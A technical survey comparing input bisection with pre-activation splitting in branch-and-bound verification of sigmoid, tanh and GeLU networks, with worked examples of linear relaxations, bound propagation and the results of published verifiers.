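# Branching on inputs or on pre-activation ranges when verifying sigmoid, tanh and GeLU networks

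## What a verifier computes, and why smooth activations leave it a choice

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network meets a requirement for every input in some region. Testing cannot do this, because even a small region holds more inputs than anyone can try, and a network that handles a large sample correctly may still fail between the sampled points. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. Many of the strongest verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits a hard problem into easier ones until a quick calculation can settle each one. The ReLU activation function consists of two straight pieces joined at zero, which is an obvious place to split. Sigmoid, tanh and GeLU, three other common activation functions, are smooth curves with no such place, and researchers disagree about what a verifier should split instead.

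### The question a verifier answers

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as proving that whenever the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. For branch-and-bound, it is more convenient to combine the network and the requirement into a single function h that returns one number. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) formulates the task this way, as proving that h(x) > 0 for every x in the input region. The region is usually a box, with a separate interval for each input coordinate.

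The standard example is image robustness. A classifier correctly assigns a picture x₀ to class c. The box contains every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, and h(x) is the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class. If h stays above 0 on the whole box, no change within that limit can alter the label. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Shi and colleagues set ε to only 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale of a pixel.

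A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the box for which h(x) ≤ 0), or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it also never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Soundness is the minimum requirement, but in practice it holds only up to floating-point rounding errors, as LeCates and Wu (2026) acknowledge for their own tool and its competitors in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

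To settle the question exactly, a verifier needs the sign of the minimum of h over the box. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that Reluplex, an exact solver of the time, could need several hours for a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. The problem can be even harder with smooth activations. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites results by Wurm that exact verification is ∃R-hard for a broad class of activations, which means at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Practical verifiers therefore compute a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative bound leaves the question open, because the true minimum may still be positive.

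### Pre-activation ranges and the three curves

A feedforward network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a bias, and applies an activation function to the result, which is called the neuron's pre-activation. Verification is difficult only because of the activation functions. Weighted sums are easy to handle because a linear function over a box reaches its minimum at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one.

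How hard an activation function is to handle depends on which part of it the neuron can reach. For each neuron, the verifier computes a pre-activation range, an interval [l, u] that provably contains the pre-activation for every input in the box. Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation. To find l, the verifier uses the smallest possible value of each previous-layer output with a positive weight and the largest possible value of each one with a negative weight. To find u, it does the reverse. The range is exact in the first layer but loose in later layers, because the calculation lets all neurons in the previous layer reach their extremes together, and there may be no input for which they do.

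The formulas of the three activation functions are:

- sigmoid: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
- tanh: tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z))
- GeLU: GeLU(z) = z·Φ(z) = (z/2)(1 + erf(z/√2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z

Sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Tanh is the same curve rescaled and shifted, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so it rises from −1 to 1. Both are convex (they bend upwards) to the left of 0 and concave to the right, with one inflection point at 0. GeLU approaches z for large positive z and 0 for large negative z, with a shallow dip in between that reaches about −0.17 near z = −0.75. Its second derivative is φ(z)(2 − z²), where φ is the normal density. This changes sign at −√2 and √2, so GeLU is concave, then convex, then concave again, as Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022) set out in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network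 Activation Functions*.

### Enclosing a curve with chords and tangents

A linear relaxation replaces the activation function with two straight lines, one that stays below it and one that stays above it over all of [l, u]. One line on each side is the common choice. Several short segments on each side would follow the curve more closely, but according to *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022), they would drastically reduce the size of network a verifier can handle.

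Where the function is convex over the range, the chord through the two end points lies above it and any tangent lies below. Where it is concave, the roles swap. A range that straddles an inflection point needs more care, since the chord may cross the curve. For sigmoid with l < 0 < u, Zhang and colleagues start the upper line at the left end point (l, σ(l)) and let it touch the curve at the point d ≥ 0 that satisfies

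(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

If d lies beyond u, the chord works as the upper line. The lower line is the mirror image, starting from the right end point. On the range [−2, 2], for example, the upper line touches the curve at d ≈ 0.92. Both lines have slope 0.204, and the relaxation gap, the vertical distance between them, is 0.055 throughout.

Although GeLU has two inflection points, bounding it is relatively simple when l < 0 < u. Shi and colleagues use the chord as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound. The tangent may touch the curve anywhere between the point where it would pass through the left end point and the point where it would pass through the right.

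| Activation | Pre-activation range | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, tanh | u ≤ 0 | chord | tangent |
| Sigmoid, tanh | l ≥ 0 | tangent | chord |
| Sigmoid, tanh | l < 0 < u | tangent through the left end point, or chord | tangent through the right end point, or chord |
| GeLU | l < 0 < u | chord | tangent between the two limits |
| GeLU | entirely on one side of 0 | at most one inflection point, so as for an S-shaped curve or its reflection | same |
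| ReLU | l < 0 < u | chord | αz for any α from 0 to 1 |
| ReLU | entirely on one side of 0 | the function itself | the function itself |

Several rows leave the verifier free to choose a point of contact or a slope, and some verifiers optimise that choice.

### Bound propagation

Two lines per neuron are enough to bound the whole network. The method goes by the name CROWN, after the framework of Zhang and colleagues, and it runs backwards from the output. The verifier starts from h written as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. It replaces each of these outputs by a line: the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, the upper line if the coefficient is negative, since either choice can only make the total smaller. The result is linear in the pre-activations of that layer, and these are themselves weighted sums of the outputs one layer down. The verifier substitutes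 those sums and repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain:

h(x) ≥ A₀x + c for every x in the box.

For a box of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is A₀x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + c, where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This value is the lower bound. Zhang and colleagues report that the computation takes about one minute on a single processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons, though it gives a weaker answer than the exact one from Reluplex.

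A small network shows the method and its weakness. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two sigmoid neurons with pre-activations z₁ = 2x and z₂ = −2x, and output h(x) = σ(z₁) + σ(z₂) − 0.95. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two sigmoids always add up to 1, so h(x) = 0.05 for every x and the property holds. Bound propagation doesn't use this identity. Both pre-activation ranges are [−2, 2], where the lower line is 0.4727 + 0.2040z. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives h(x) ≥ 0.9454 − 0.95 = −0.0046. This bound is negative, so the verifier has not proved the property.

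The same backward pass also improves the pre-activation ranges if the verifier treats a hidden neuron as though it were the output. Luna, the tool of LeCates and Wu, first runs an interval pass through the whole network, then backward passes from the hidden layers to tighten the ranges, and finally a backward pass from the output. Tighter ranges give tighter lines, which in turn tighten the ranges in later layers. However, every layer needs its own pass. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) gives a running time on the order of L² for L layers, and De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, observe that computing these intermediate ranges can easily become the bottleneck.

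### The branch-and-bound loop

When the first bound is negative, the verifier starts to divide:

1. Put the original problem into a pool of open subproblems.
2. Take one subproblem out of the pool and cut it in two, by halving the interval of some variable.
3. Compute a new lower bound for each half by bound propagation, with the narrower interval.
4. Discard every half whose bound is positive, because the property holds there. Return the others to the pool.
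5. Stop with a proof when the pool is empty, with a counterexample if some input gives h(x) ≤ 0, or without an answer when time runs out.

The halves together cover the original problem, so an empty pool is a proof for the whole box. Looking for counterexamples takes little computation, since De Palma and colleagues need only evaluate the network at a promising point. Any value of h that the network takes is an upper bound on the minimum.

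In the tiny network, splitting the input once at x = 0 is enough. For x between 0 and 1, the pre-activation ranges shrink to [0, 2] and [−2, 0]. The lower lines become the chord 0.5000 + 0.1904z₁ and the parallel tangent 0.4591 + 0.1904z₂, which together give h(x) ≥ 0.0091. The other half has the same bound by symmetry, so no subproblems remain in the pool.

### ReLU becomes linear after one cut, smooth activations never do

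The ReLU function is max(z, 0). De Palma and colleagues call a ReLU neuron passing if l ≥ 0, blocking if u ≤ 0 and ambiguous otherwise. Only ambiguous neurons need a relaxation, because a passing neuron returns z and a blocking neuron returns 0. An ambiguous range is always cut at 0, which makes the neuron passing in one half and blocking in the other, with no relaxation gap in either. With N ambiguous neurons there are at most 2^N combinations of halves, a finite but possibly enormous number. The whole network is linear within each combination, so a linear program can settle each one exactly.

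Cutting sigmoid's input range never leaves a linear piece, because no stretch of the curve, however short, is straight. The same is true of tanh and GeLU. Cutting sigmoid on [−2, 2] at the inflection point gives a convex half and a concave half, but on each half the gap between the chord and the parallel tangent is still 0.041, compared with 0.055 before. Cutting [0, 2] again at 1 reduces the gap to 0.007 on the left piece and 0.012 on the right. More cuts shrink the gap further but never remove it. A verifier may therefore have good reason to split a smooth neuron again, however many times it has already split it.

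This leaves two decisions that are either absent or easier with ReLU networks. One is where to split the range. Sigmoid's inflection point is a reasonable choice when the range contains it, but a range such as [1, 3] has no obvious place to split. The verifier needs a rule for picking a branching point p between l and u, and the simplest is to take the midpoint.

The other decision is which variable to cut. Step 2 of the loop allows input splitting, which halves the input box along one coordinate, and pre-activation splitting, which divides one neuron's range [l, u] into [l, p] and [p, u]. In the tiny network, cutting the input narrowed both pre-activation ranges at once. Suppose the verifier instead cuts z₁ at 0 and leaves the range of z₂ at [−2, 2], as Shi and colleagues do for speed with every neuron other than the one they branch on. The half with z₁ ≤ 0 then remains unproved whichever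 valid lines the verifier draws, and it needs at least one more cut. But input splitting looks unusually good on a network with one input and two neurons. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and halving the interval of one of them may barely change any neuron's range.

Experience with ReLU networks does not settle the choice for smooth activations either. De Palma and colleagues cite evidence that splitting on activations is preferable for convolutional networks (the usual design for images) with around a thousand neurons. But splitting a ReLU neuron makes it exactly linear in each branch, while splitting a sigmoid only makes it closer to linear.

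This has led to three views. The first is that the verifier should bisect the inputs, because one cut can narrow the range of every neuron that depends on that input, and the network may have far fewer inputs than neurons. The second is that it should split pre-activation ranges, each time choosing a neuron whose curvature loosens the bound most, as Shi and colleagues' verifier GenBaB does. The third is that better bounding lines and narrower ranges can tighten the bound without branching on neurons at all, so the verifier doesn't need to choose a neuron or a branching point.

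## The case for bisecting the inputs

Input splitting is simple to implement because each subproblem has the same network and property as the original problem, with a smaller input box. The verifier can bound each subproblem with the code it uses for the original.

### The algorithm

Let [aᵢ, bᵢ] be the interval of input coordinate i and wᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ its width. One step of the algorithm runs as follows:

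1. Choose a coordinate i.
2. Cut the box at the midpoint mᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2, so that xᵢ lies in [aᵢ, mᵢ] in one half and in [mᵢ, bᵢ] in the other. All other coordinates keep their intervals.
3. In each half, recompute the pre-activation range of every neuron from the first layer to the last, and draw new lines over the new ranges.
4. Bound h on each half, and discard or keep the half as in any branch-and-bound loop.

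*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) writes this as a recursion for ReLU networks and also tests whether any ReLU neuron in a box is ambiguous. If none is, the relaxation is exact there, so a failed proof means that a violation exists. Sigmoid, tanh and GeLU networks never pass that test, so a verifier for them must rely on the bounds and on a separate search for counterexamples.

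That search is easy here because each subproblem is a box, so the corner that minimizes the linear lower bound A₀x + c is a valid input to try. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) choose candidates this way in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*. Their tool took 53 seconds in total over 180 verification tasks, compared with 66 seconds when it tried the centre of each box instead.

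Step 3 can produce a lower bound on half a box that is looser than the bound on the whole box, because the verifier draws different lines for each. The true minimum over the half can't be lower than the minimum over the whole. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], the lower line is 0.4727 + 0.2040z. On the left half, [−2, 0], the tangent parallel to the chord is 0.4591 + 0.1904z, which is a worse bound at z = 0 than the line it replaces. Kern and colleagues found the same problem with ReLU relaxations. They store the parent box's bounds, for the output and for every hidden neuron, and update a bound only when the new one is tighter. This is sound for any activation, because any bound that holds on the parent box also holds on its halves.

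### What one cut does to the neurons

The main argument for input splitting is that a single split can narrow ranges throughout the network. In the first layer, the pre-activation range of neuron j has width Σᵢ |Wⱼᵢ|wᵢ, where wᵢ is the width of input i's range and Wⱼᵢ is the weight from that input. Halving wᵢ reduces this width by |Wⱼᵢ|wᵢ/2, so every neuron with a non-zero weight on input i gets a narrower range in both halves. Ranges in later layers usually narrow too. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) makes this point against splitting on a ReLU neuron, which may not narrow the ranges in earlier layers. However, the verifier must recompute all ranges after every input split.

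Bisecting an input shrinks each range less when the network has more inputs. If five inputs contribute equally to a first-layer neuron, halving one input's interval narrows the neuron's range by a tenth. With 3,072 equal inputs, the same cut narrows it by less than 0.02%.

A second argument for bisecting the inputs is that it reduces the error interval arithmetic makes by ignoring dependence between quantities. Kern and colleagues give the simplest case, subtracting a variable from itself. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for x − x, although the answer is always 0. Bisecting the input shrinks that interval to [−1, 1] on each half, and each further bisection halves its width again, though the error never disappears completely.

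Input cuts also keep the neurons consistent with one another. In the small network of the previous section, z₁ = 2x and z₂ = −2x always have opposite signs. Cutting x at 0 produces two subproblems, one for each possible pair of signs. Cutting both pre-activation ranges at 0, without relating them, would produce four, two of which contain no input except x = 0. A verifier could discard those two only by tracing the conditions on z₁ and z₂ back to x. Input splitting doesn't need that step because its subproblems carry only simple bounds on each input, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out.

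Branching on inputs can also leave the verifier fewer candidates to choose from at each cut. The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 ReLU networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each has 5 inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons. A verifier that branches on neurons has up to 300 candidates for each cut, while one that branches on inputs has 5. Doubling the width of every hidden layer would raise the maximum number of neuron candidates to 600 without adding any inputs.

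Finally, the algorithm does not depend on the activation function. The verifier splits an input interval at its midpoint whether the neurons are ReLU or GeLU, so it needs no rule for choosing a branching point on the activation curve. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that input splitting works with tanh and sigmoid as well as ReLU, and cites a proof that it is δ-complete for any activation. The verifier can also use any bounding method. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) treats branching and bounding as separate components, so an improvement to one can be combined with any version of the other.

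Few of these authors recommend input splitting for images. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* claims high effectiveness only for small problems with few inputs. Ugare and colleagues use input splitting for ACAS Xu and ReLU splitting for their image classifiers.

### Choosing the coordinate

The simplest rule cuts the longest edge, the coordinate with the largest wᵢ. It uses no information about the network, so it works unchanged for smooth activations, but it depends on the units of the inputs. In one ACAS Xu property, the distance ranges from 0 to 60,760 and an angle from −3.14 to 3.14. In these raw units, the verifier would have to halve the distance's interval 14 times before it became shorter than the angle's, so the inputs need a common scale first.

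Another rule is to cut the coordinate with the largest smear value Uᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the coordinate's width and Uᵢ is an upper bound on |∂h/∂xᵢ| over the box. To find Uᵢ, the verifier bounds the network's Jacobian, which is the product of the weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between each consecutive pair. Each slope is 0 or 1 for ReLU, but for a smooth activation the verifier has to use an interval of slopes over the neuron's pre-activation range. Sigmoid's slope is largest at 0, where it equals 1/4, or at the endpoint nearer to 0 if the range excludes 0. GeLU's slope can be anywhere from about −0.13 to 1.13, so the calculation has to allow for both signs.

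Rubies-Royo and colleagues object that Uᵢ may be very loose, and that even an attainable value may occur only in a tiny part of the box. They also argue that the rule measures the wrong thing, since the relaxations cause the error and the gradient does not. A small tanh example supports them. Take

h(x₁, x₂) = 40 tanh(0.1x₁) + tanh(3x₂) + 6, with both inputs in [−1, 1].

The largest slopes are 4 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, which gives smear values of 8 and 6, so the rule cuts x₁. But the first neuron only reaches pre-activations between −0.1 and 0.1, where tanh is almost straight. With one line above and one below each tanh curve, the lower bound is 0.652 below the true minimum, and only 0.007 of that gap comes from x₁. Cutting x₂ at 0 reduces the gap to 0.443, while cutting x₁ hardly changes it.

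Kern and colleagues score each input by its effect on the neurons' ranges. Their tool bounds each pre-activation from below and above by linear functions of the inputs, with coefficients lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ for input i and neuron j. After a cut of input i, the smallest value of the lower function rises by |lᵢⱼ|wᵢ/2 in one of the halves, and the largest value of the upper function falls by |uᵢⱼ|wᵢ/2 in one of them. The score adds up these improvements:

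s(xᵢ) = Σⱼ ½ wᵢ(|lᵢⱼ| + |uᵢⱼ|),

where the sum runs over the ambiguous ReLU neurons. On the 180 ACAS Xu tasks the full tool solved 178 in 53 seconds. Without the score it solved 177 and took 346 seconds. The quality of the bounds mattered even more, however. The tool treats some hidden neurons as additional symbolic variables, which preserves part of the dependence between later neurons. Without those variables it solved only 169 tasks and needed 1,391 seconds.

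For a smooth network the sum has to change, because every neuron has a relaxation gap and "ambiguous" no longer identifies the neurons that matter. Including all neurons would work in the tanh example, where the scores are 0.2 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. It would fail if the factor 40 were 10,000, because the scores don't include the weights that follow a neuron. The scores would stay the same, but the first neuron would cause most of the shortfall, about 1.7 against 0.645. A better version for smooth activations would multiply each neuron's term by its relaxation gap and by its coefficient in the output bound.

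The rule that Rubies-Royo and colleagues propose estimates what each cut would do to the relaxations. Their method finds every pre-activation range by linear programming. The solver also returns shadow prices, the rates at which an optimal value changes as a constraint moves. From these the verifier works out how fast each l and u changes as a face of the input box moves inwards. Halving the box moves one face to the centre, which gives estimates l′ and u′ for every neuron without solving any new programs. The verifier then picks the cut with the smallest value of

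Σ u′·|l′|, summed over the neurons with l′ < 0 < u′.

For ReLU this is a sensible measure of error. The tightest convex region around an ambiguous ReLU is a triangle with area u|l|/2, so the sum is twice the total area of these triangles.

On ACAS Xu, the rule was faster than the smear value for 8 of 10 properties. The largest gain was on property 3, where it needed 164 subproblems instead of 464 and took 36% of the running time. It did worse on property 8, needing 245 subproblems instead of 95, though that property applies to only one network.

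This score needs more repair than the others before it can serve a smooth network. A sigmoid neuron with range [0, 2] would contribute nothing to the sum, since l = 0, yet its relaxation gap is 0.041. The area between its two lines could replace the product. The verifier would also need to know how the lines move with l and u. For ReLU the slope of the upper line is u/(u − l), which is easy to differentiate. For sigmoid the point of contact d has no closed formula, but differentiating the equation that defines it gives

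∂d/∂l = (σ′(d) − σ′(l)) / (σ″(d)(d − l)).

Neither Kern and colleagues nor Rubies-Royo and colleagues tested smooth activations, so their speed-ups are evidence about ReLU networks only.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can choose a cut without scores by bisecting each input coordinate in turn and keeping the cut that gives the best output bound. This takes two bound computations per coordinate, or 10 for ACAS Xu and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Lu and Kumar describe a faster variant that estimates the output bounds with a formula for ReLU networks. For smooth activations, CROWN can replace that formula with no other changes.

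### Hiding the neurons from the solver

Engineers have faced the same choice in global optimisation, which seeks the best value of a function and a proof that no better one exists. They often fit a small tanh network to measurements of a chemical process, then look for the inputs that minimise the cost of the process. Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, compare two ways of formulating such a problem for a branch-and-bound solver.

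In the full-space formulation, the neurons are variables too. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m tanh neurons, the problem is

minimise c + Σⱼ vⱼyⱼ
subject to zⱼ = βⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ and yⱼ = tanh(zⱼ) for every neuron j.

The solver has n + 2m variables and may branch on any of them, including a pre-activation zⱼ. The reduced-space formulation substitutes the equations into the objective:

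minimise c + Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(βⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ) over the input box.

Both problems have the same minimum, because the inputs determine every z and y. But the second has only the n inputs as variables, so the solver can branch only on them. MAiNGO, the solver of Schweidtmann and Mitsos, bisects the longest edge.

Their main reason for hiding the neurons from the solver is that the worst-case running time of branch-and-bound grows exponentially with the size of the problem. General-purpose solvers enlarge the full-space problem further by adding auxiliary variables for their relaxations. These solvers also require tight bounds on every variable, which the user can supply easily for a temperature or a flow rate but not for a neuron in the middle of a network. Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022), in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*, add that the size of the reduced-space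 problem does not depend on the type of model, whereas the full-space problem may grow with each layer and neuron. They also note that the common encoding of ReLU, with one yes-or-no variable per neuron, rules out the reduced-space form because the solver must control those variables. Tanh needs no such encoding because it has no separate pieces.

The reduced-space formulation cut the number of variables from 101 to 2 in a test on a standard function of two inputs, and from 97 to 1 for a plant with two air compressors, each modelled by a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons. MAiNGO solved the reduced-space compressor problem in 0.23 seconds but failed to solve the full-space version in 100,000 seconds. The gap is partly due to MAiNGO's poor handling of full-space problems. BARON, a commercial full-space solver, finished in 25 seconds with the most favourable way of writing tanh, but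 ran out of time with three others.

### Weak relaxations and the exact envelopes of tanh

Schweidtmann and Mitsos warn that their own reduced-space approach has to carry one relaxation through the entire network, which may leave it weak when the network is large. A full-space solver instead relaxes each equation separately and has variables for the intermediate results.

McCormick relaxations enclose a function between a convex function below and a concave function above. The method builds them step by step from the relaxations of simpler functions. For a weighted sum, the sign of each weight determines whether to use the lower or the upper function, as it does for the two lines in CROWN. For a tanh neuron, the method applies a convex lower bound of tanh to the lower function of the pre-activation, and a concave upper bound to the upper function. The result encloses the network's output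 as a function of the inputs alone, and its bounds can be curved, whereas CROWN's are linear.

They answer the objection by making the step at each neuron as tight as possible. The convex envelope of tanh on [l, u] is the highest convex function that stays below the curve. If l < 0 < u, the envelope follows the curve from l to a point p ≤ 0, then follows the tangent at p to the right end point. This tangent is also the lower line in a linear relaxation. On [−1, 1], p ≈ −0.46. If the range contains no such point, the envelope is the chord. The concave envelope is the mirror image, and rescaling converts both to sigmoid.

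Without these envelopes, a solver has to assemble tanh from exponentials and relax the parts separately. The way of writing the formula then makes a large difference. The version 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1) contains z once and gives tighter relaxations than (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), which contains it twice and so suffers from the dependency problem. Schweidtmann and Mitsos measured the effect on a network with three inputs that models the fermentation of glucose. All three runs used the reduced-space formulation and the same solver:

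| Relaxation of tanh | Iterations | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact envelopes | 57 | 0.11 |
| 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1) | 789 | 0.91 |
| (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) | 49,267,409 | 13,969.50 |

This is strong evidence that the relaxation of each neuron matters, but it comes from a very small network. Bounds from exact envelopes can also still be loose, because the sum of two envelopes need not be the envelope of the sum. For example, the network σ(2x) + σ(−2x) − 0.95 equals 0.05 everywhere, but near x = 0 both convex envelopes coincide with the straight lower lines that CROWN used. The McCormick bound is therefore again −0.0046, and the solver still has to bisect x.

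Their hardest test problem suggests that this weakness can dominate. It uses 14 networks of 10 to 20 neurons each to model a plant that makes cumene, an industrial chemical. The reduced-space formulation has 5 variables instead of 794, but MAiNGO did not solve it in 100,000 seconds. The gap between its upper and lower bounds was still 8 × 10¹⁰ with the exact envelopes, hardly better than the 10¹¹ with the best exponential formula. A run that spent less effort on the upper bound processed more than twice as many boxes and reduced the gap to 10⁵. BARON did worse in the full space, where it never improved its initial lower bound. Schweidtmann and Mitsos think the slow convergence probably comes from propagating relaxations through so many networks and equations, and conclude that their method currently suits shallow networks better than deep ones.

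## The case for splitting pre-activation ranges

Bound propagation handles weighted sums exactly and loses accuracy only where it replaces an activation function with a line. The case for pre-activation splitting is that a verifier should therefore split only at the few activation functions that matter for the property it is checking.

A short formula shows where the loss arises. Let Aⱼ be the coefficient of neuron j's output when the backward pass reaches it. Let gⱼ be the vertical distance between the activation function and the line that the verifier puts in its place. Then for every x in the box

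h(x) = A₀x + c + Σⱼ |Aⱼ| gⱼ(zⱼ(x)),

where the sum runs over all hidden neurons and no term is negative. In the small network σ(2x) + σ(−2x) − 0.95, both coefficients are 1, and at x = 0 each sigmoid lies 0.0273 above its lower line. The two terms add up to 0.0546, which is the difference between the true value of 0.05 and the bound of −0.0046.

A neuron contributes little to the sum if its coefficient is close to 0 or if its range covers an almost straight stretch of the curve. The coefficients depend on the property and the ranges depend on the input box, so the neurons with large terms differ from one problem to the next. Splitting neuron j narrows its range and reduces gⱼ directly. A midpoint split halves the range, whereas splitting an input may barely change it when there are thousands of inputs.

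*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports that branching on ReLU neurons solved problems with many inputs and convolutional layers, where earlier methods often failed. However, a verifier that branches on neurons has to connect each split to the inputs, because the condition z ≤ p restricts a hidden neuron's pre-activation z and does not describe a smaller box of inputs.

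### Earlier ways to cut an S-shaped neuron

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) presents VeriNet, a verifier that splits sigmoid and tanh neurons as well as ReLU neurons. VeriNet works forwards from the inputs. For each neuron, it computes a list of errors and one linear function of the inputs, which assumes that every earlier neuron lies on its lower line. The error Eₖₕ is the most that the function for neuron k could change if an earlier neuron h moved from its lower line to its upper line. It starts as the largest gap between the two lines of neuron h, and the slopes and weights of later layers then scale it.

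At the output, these errors show how much each hidden neuron loosens the bounds on the class scores. Let c be the correct class and T the set of other classes that VeriNet has not yet ruled out. The impact score of neuron h is

s(h) = |T| · |min(E_ch, 0)| + Σ max(E_th, 0), summed over the classes t in T.

The first term measures how far the neuron can lower the bound on class c. VeriNet multiplies it by the number of remaining classes, because raising this bound helps against all of them. The second term measures how far the neuron can raise the bounds on the other classes. VeriNet splits the neuron with the highest score. The score depends on both the relaxation gap and the weights that follow the neuron.

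VeriNet places the branching point where the output is halfway between its two extremes:

σ(p) = (σ(l) + σ(u)) / 2.

For sigmoid on [0, 4] this gives p ≈ 1.05, well to the left of the midpoint. VeriNet then redraws the neuron's lines over the shorter range and passes a condition on the inputs to a linear programming solver. Because the pre-activation z is not generally a linear function of the inputs, VeriNet bases this condition on a linear lower bound, z_l(x). Any input with z ≤ p also satisfies z_l(x) ≤ p, so the solver can safely discard inputs with z_l(x) > p. For the range above p, VeriNet uses the linear upper bound in the same way.

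Most of the evidence for this choice of neuron comes from ReLU networks. VeriNet was about ten times faster than Neurify, which finished splitting one layer before moving to the next, on most of the images that VeriNet proved safe after branching. On sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, VeriNet proved more cases than DeepPoly, a verifier that does not branch, but Henriksen and Lomuscio think most of this gain probably comes from VeriNet's tighter bounding lines.

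The impact score also suits ReLU better than smooth activations, because it counts a neuron's entire error as if one split could remove it. That is correct for ReLU, but with a smooth activation some of the error remains after every split.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use failed proofs to decide where to cut. They verify classifiers against changes such as fog or shear, which they model with a second neural network that generates the altered images. This generator ends in one sigmoid per pixel value, so it has 784 sigmoids for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Their method refines the relaxation only when it has to:

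1. Enclose each sigmoid between two lines and ask Marabou, a verifier for piecewise linear networks, to prove the property.
2. If Marabou returns a counterexample, compare the pre-activation p and the output q that it assigns to each sigmoid. The counterexample is real if q = σ(p) for all of them.
3. Otherwise, take sigmoids with q ≠ σ(p) and give each a new bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve at (p, σ(p)).
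4. Run Marabou again with the new bounds.

The new bound for a sigmoid is

b(z) = σ(p) + β(z − p) if z ≤ p, and σ(p) + γ(z − p) if z > p.

The bound through the curve at z = p is a lower bound if the counterexample (p, q) lies below the curve and an upper bound if it lies above. Suppose a sigmoid's input range is [−2, 2] and the counterexample is (1, 0.68). The original lower line allows this point because its height at z = 1 is only 0.677. A lower bound through the curve at z = 1 has height 0.731 there, so it rules the point out. The tightest slopes that keep this bound below the curve are β ≈ 0.236 to the left of z = 1 and γ ≈ 0.150 to the right.

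This bound bends downwards at z = 1, so the region above it is not convex. The solver may therefore have to consider z ≤ 1 and z > 1 separately, which in effect splits the pre-activation range at the value from the failed proof. Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to exclude such a point, though sometimes a single tangent is enough and no split is needed.

Wu and colleagues add at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round. Their tests give some support for keeping the number small. With a growth factor of 1.5 instead of 2, they solved 10, 8 and 7 of ten MNIST problems with initial limits of 10, 30 and 50, respectively. They solved nine CIFAR-10 problems with each limit. They also tried giving every sigmoid a finer piecewise linear bound at the start, which was much slower.

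The refinement itself brought moderate gains. For one generator and classifier on sheared MNIST digits, Marabou could prove changes of up to 0.139 harmless on average when it branched only on the ReLU neurons, and up to 0.157 when it also refined the sigmoids. The average proof time rose from 7.8 to 84.1 seconds, partly because larger changes are harder to verify.

Wu and colleagues also started from PRIMA, a tighter relaxation that bounds groups of neurons together. Refinement raised the number of verified MNIST images from 52 to 65 on a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, and from 65 to 75 on one with six layers of 200. They report a much larger gain, from 57 to 96, on a network with nine layers of 100 neurons. But Shi and colleagues attacked that network directly and found that at most 92 of the first 100 images could be provable, so at least some of the 96 results appear to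 be wrong.

A third approach tries to ensure that a split never makes the bound worse. Kern and colleagues do this for input splitting by storing the old bounds. Xue (2024), in *Verification Based Trustworthiness Assurance for Deep Neural Networks*, does it through the choice of split. His framework for S-shaped activations, SigBaB, uses the parent problem's lines and the curve's concavity to divide the activation function into several segments, each with a new pair of lines, so that the subproblems' bounds are never looser than the parent's.

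Xue also describes how to choose which neuron's range to cut in a wider range of networks. The method traces the input that minimises the parent's bound through the layers and uses the resulting values to estimate how much each cut would improve the bound. He proves that, for some cuts, the parent's solution already gives the minimum of one subproblem, so the verifier can skip calculating it.

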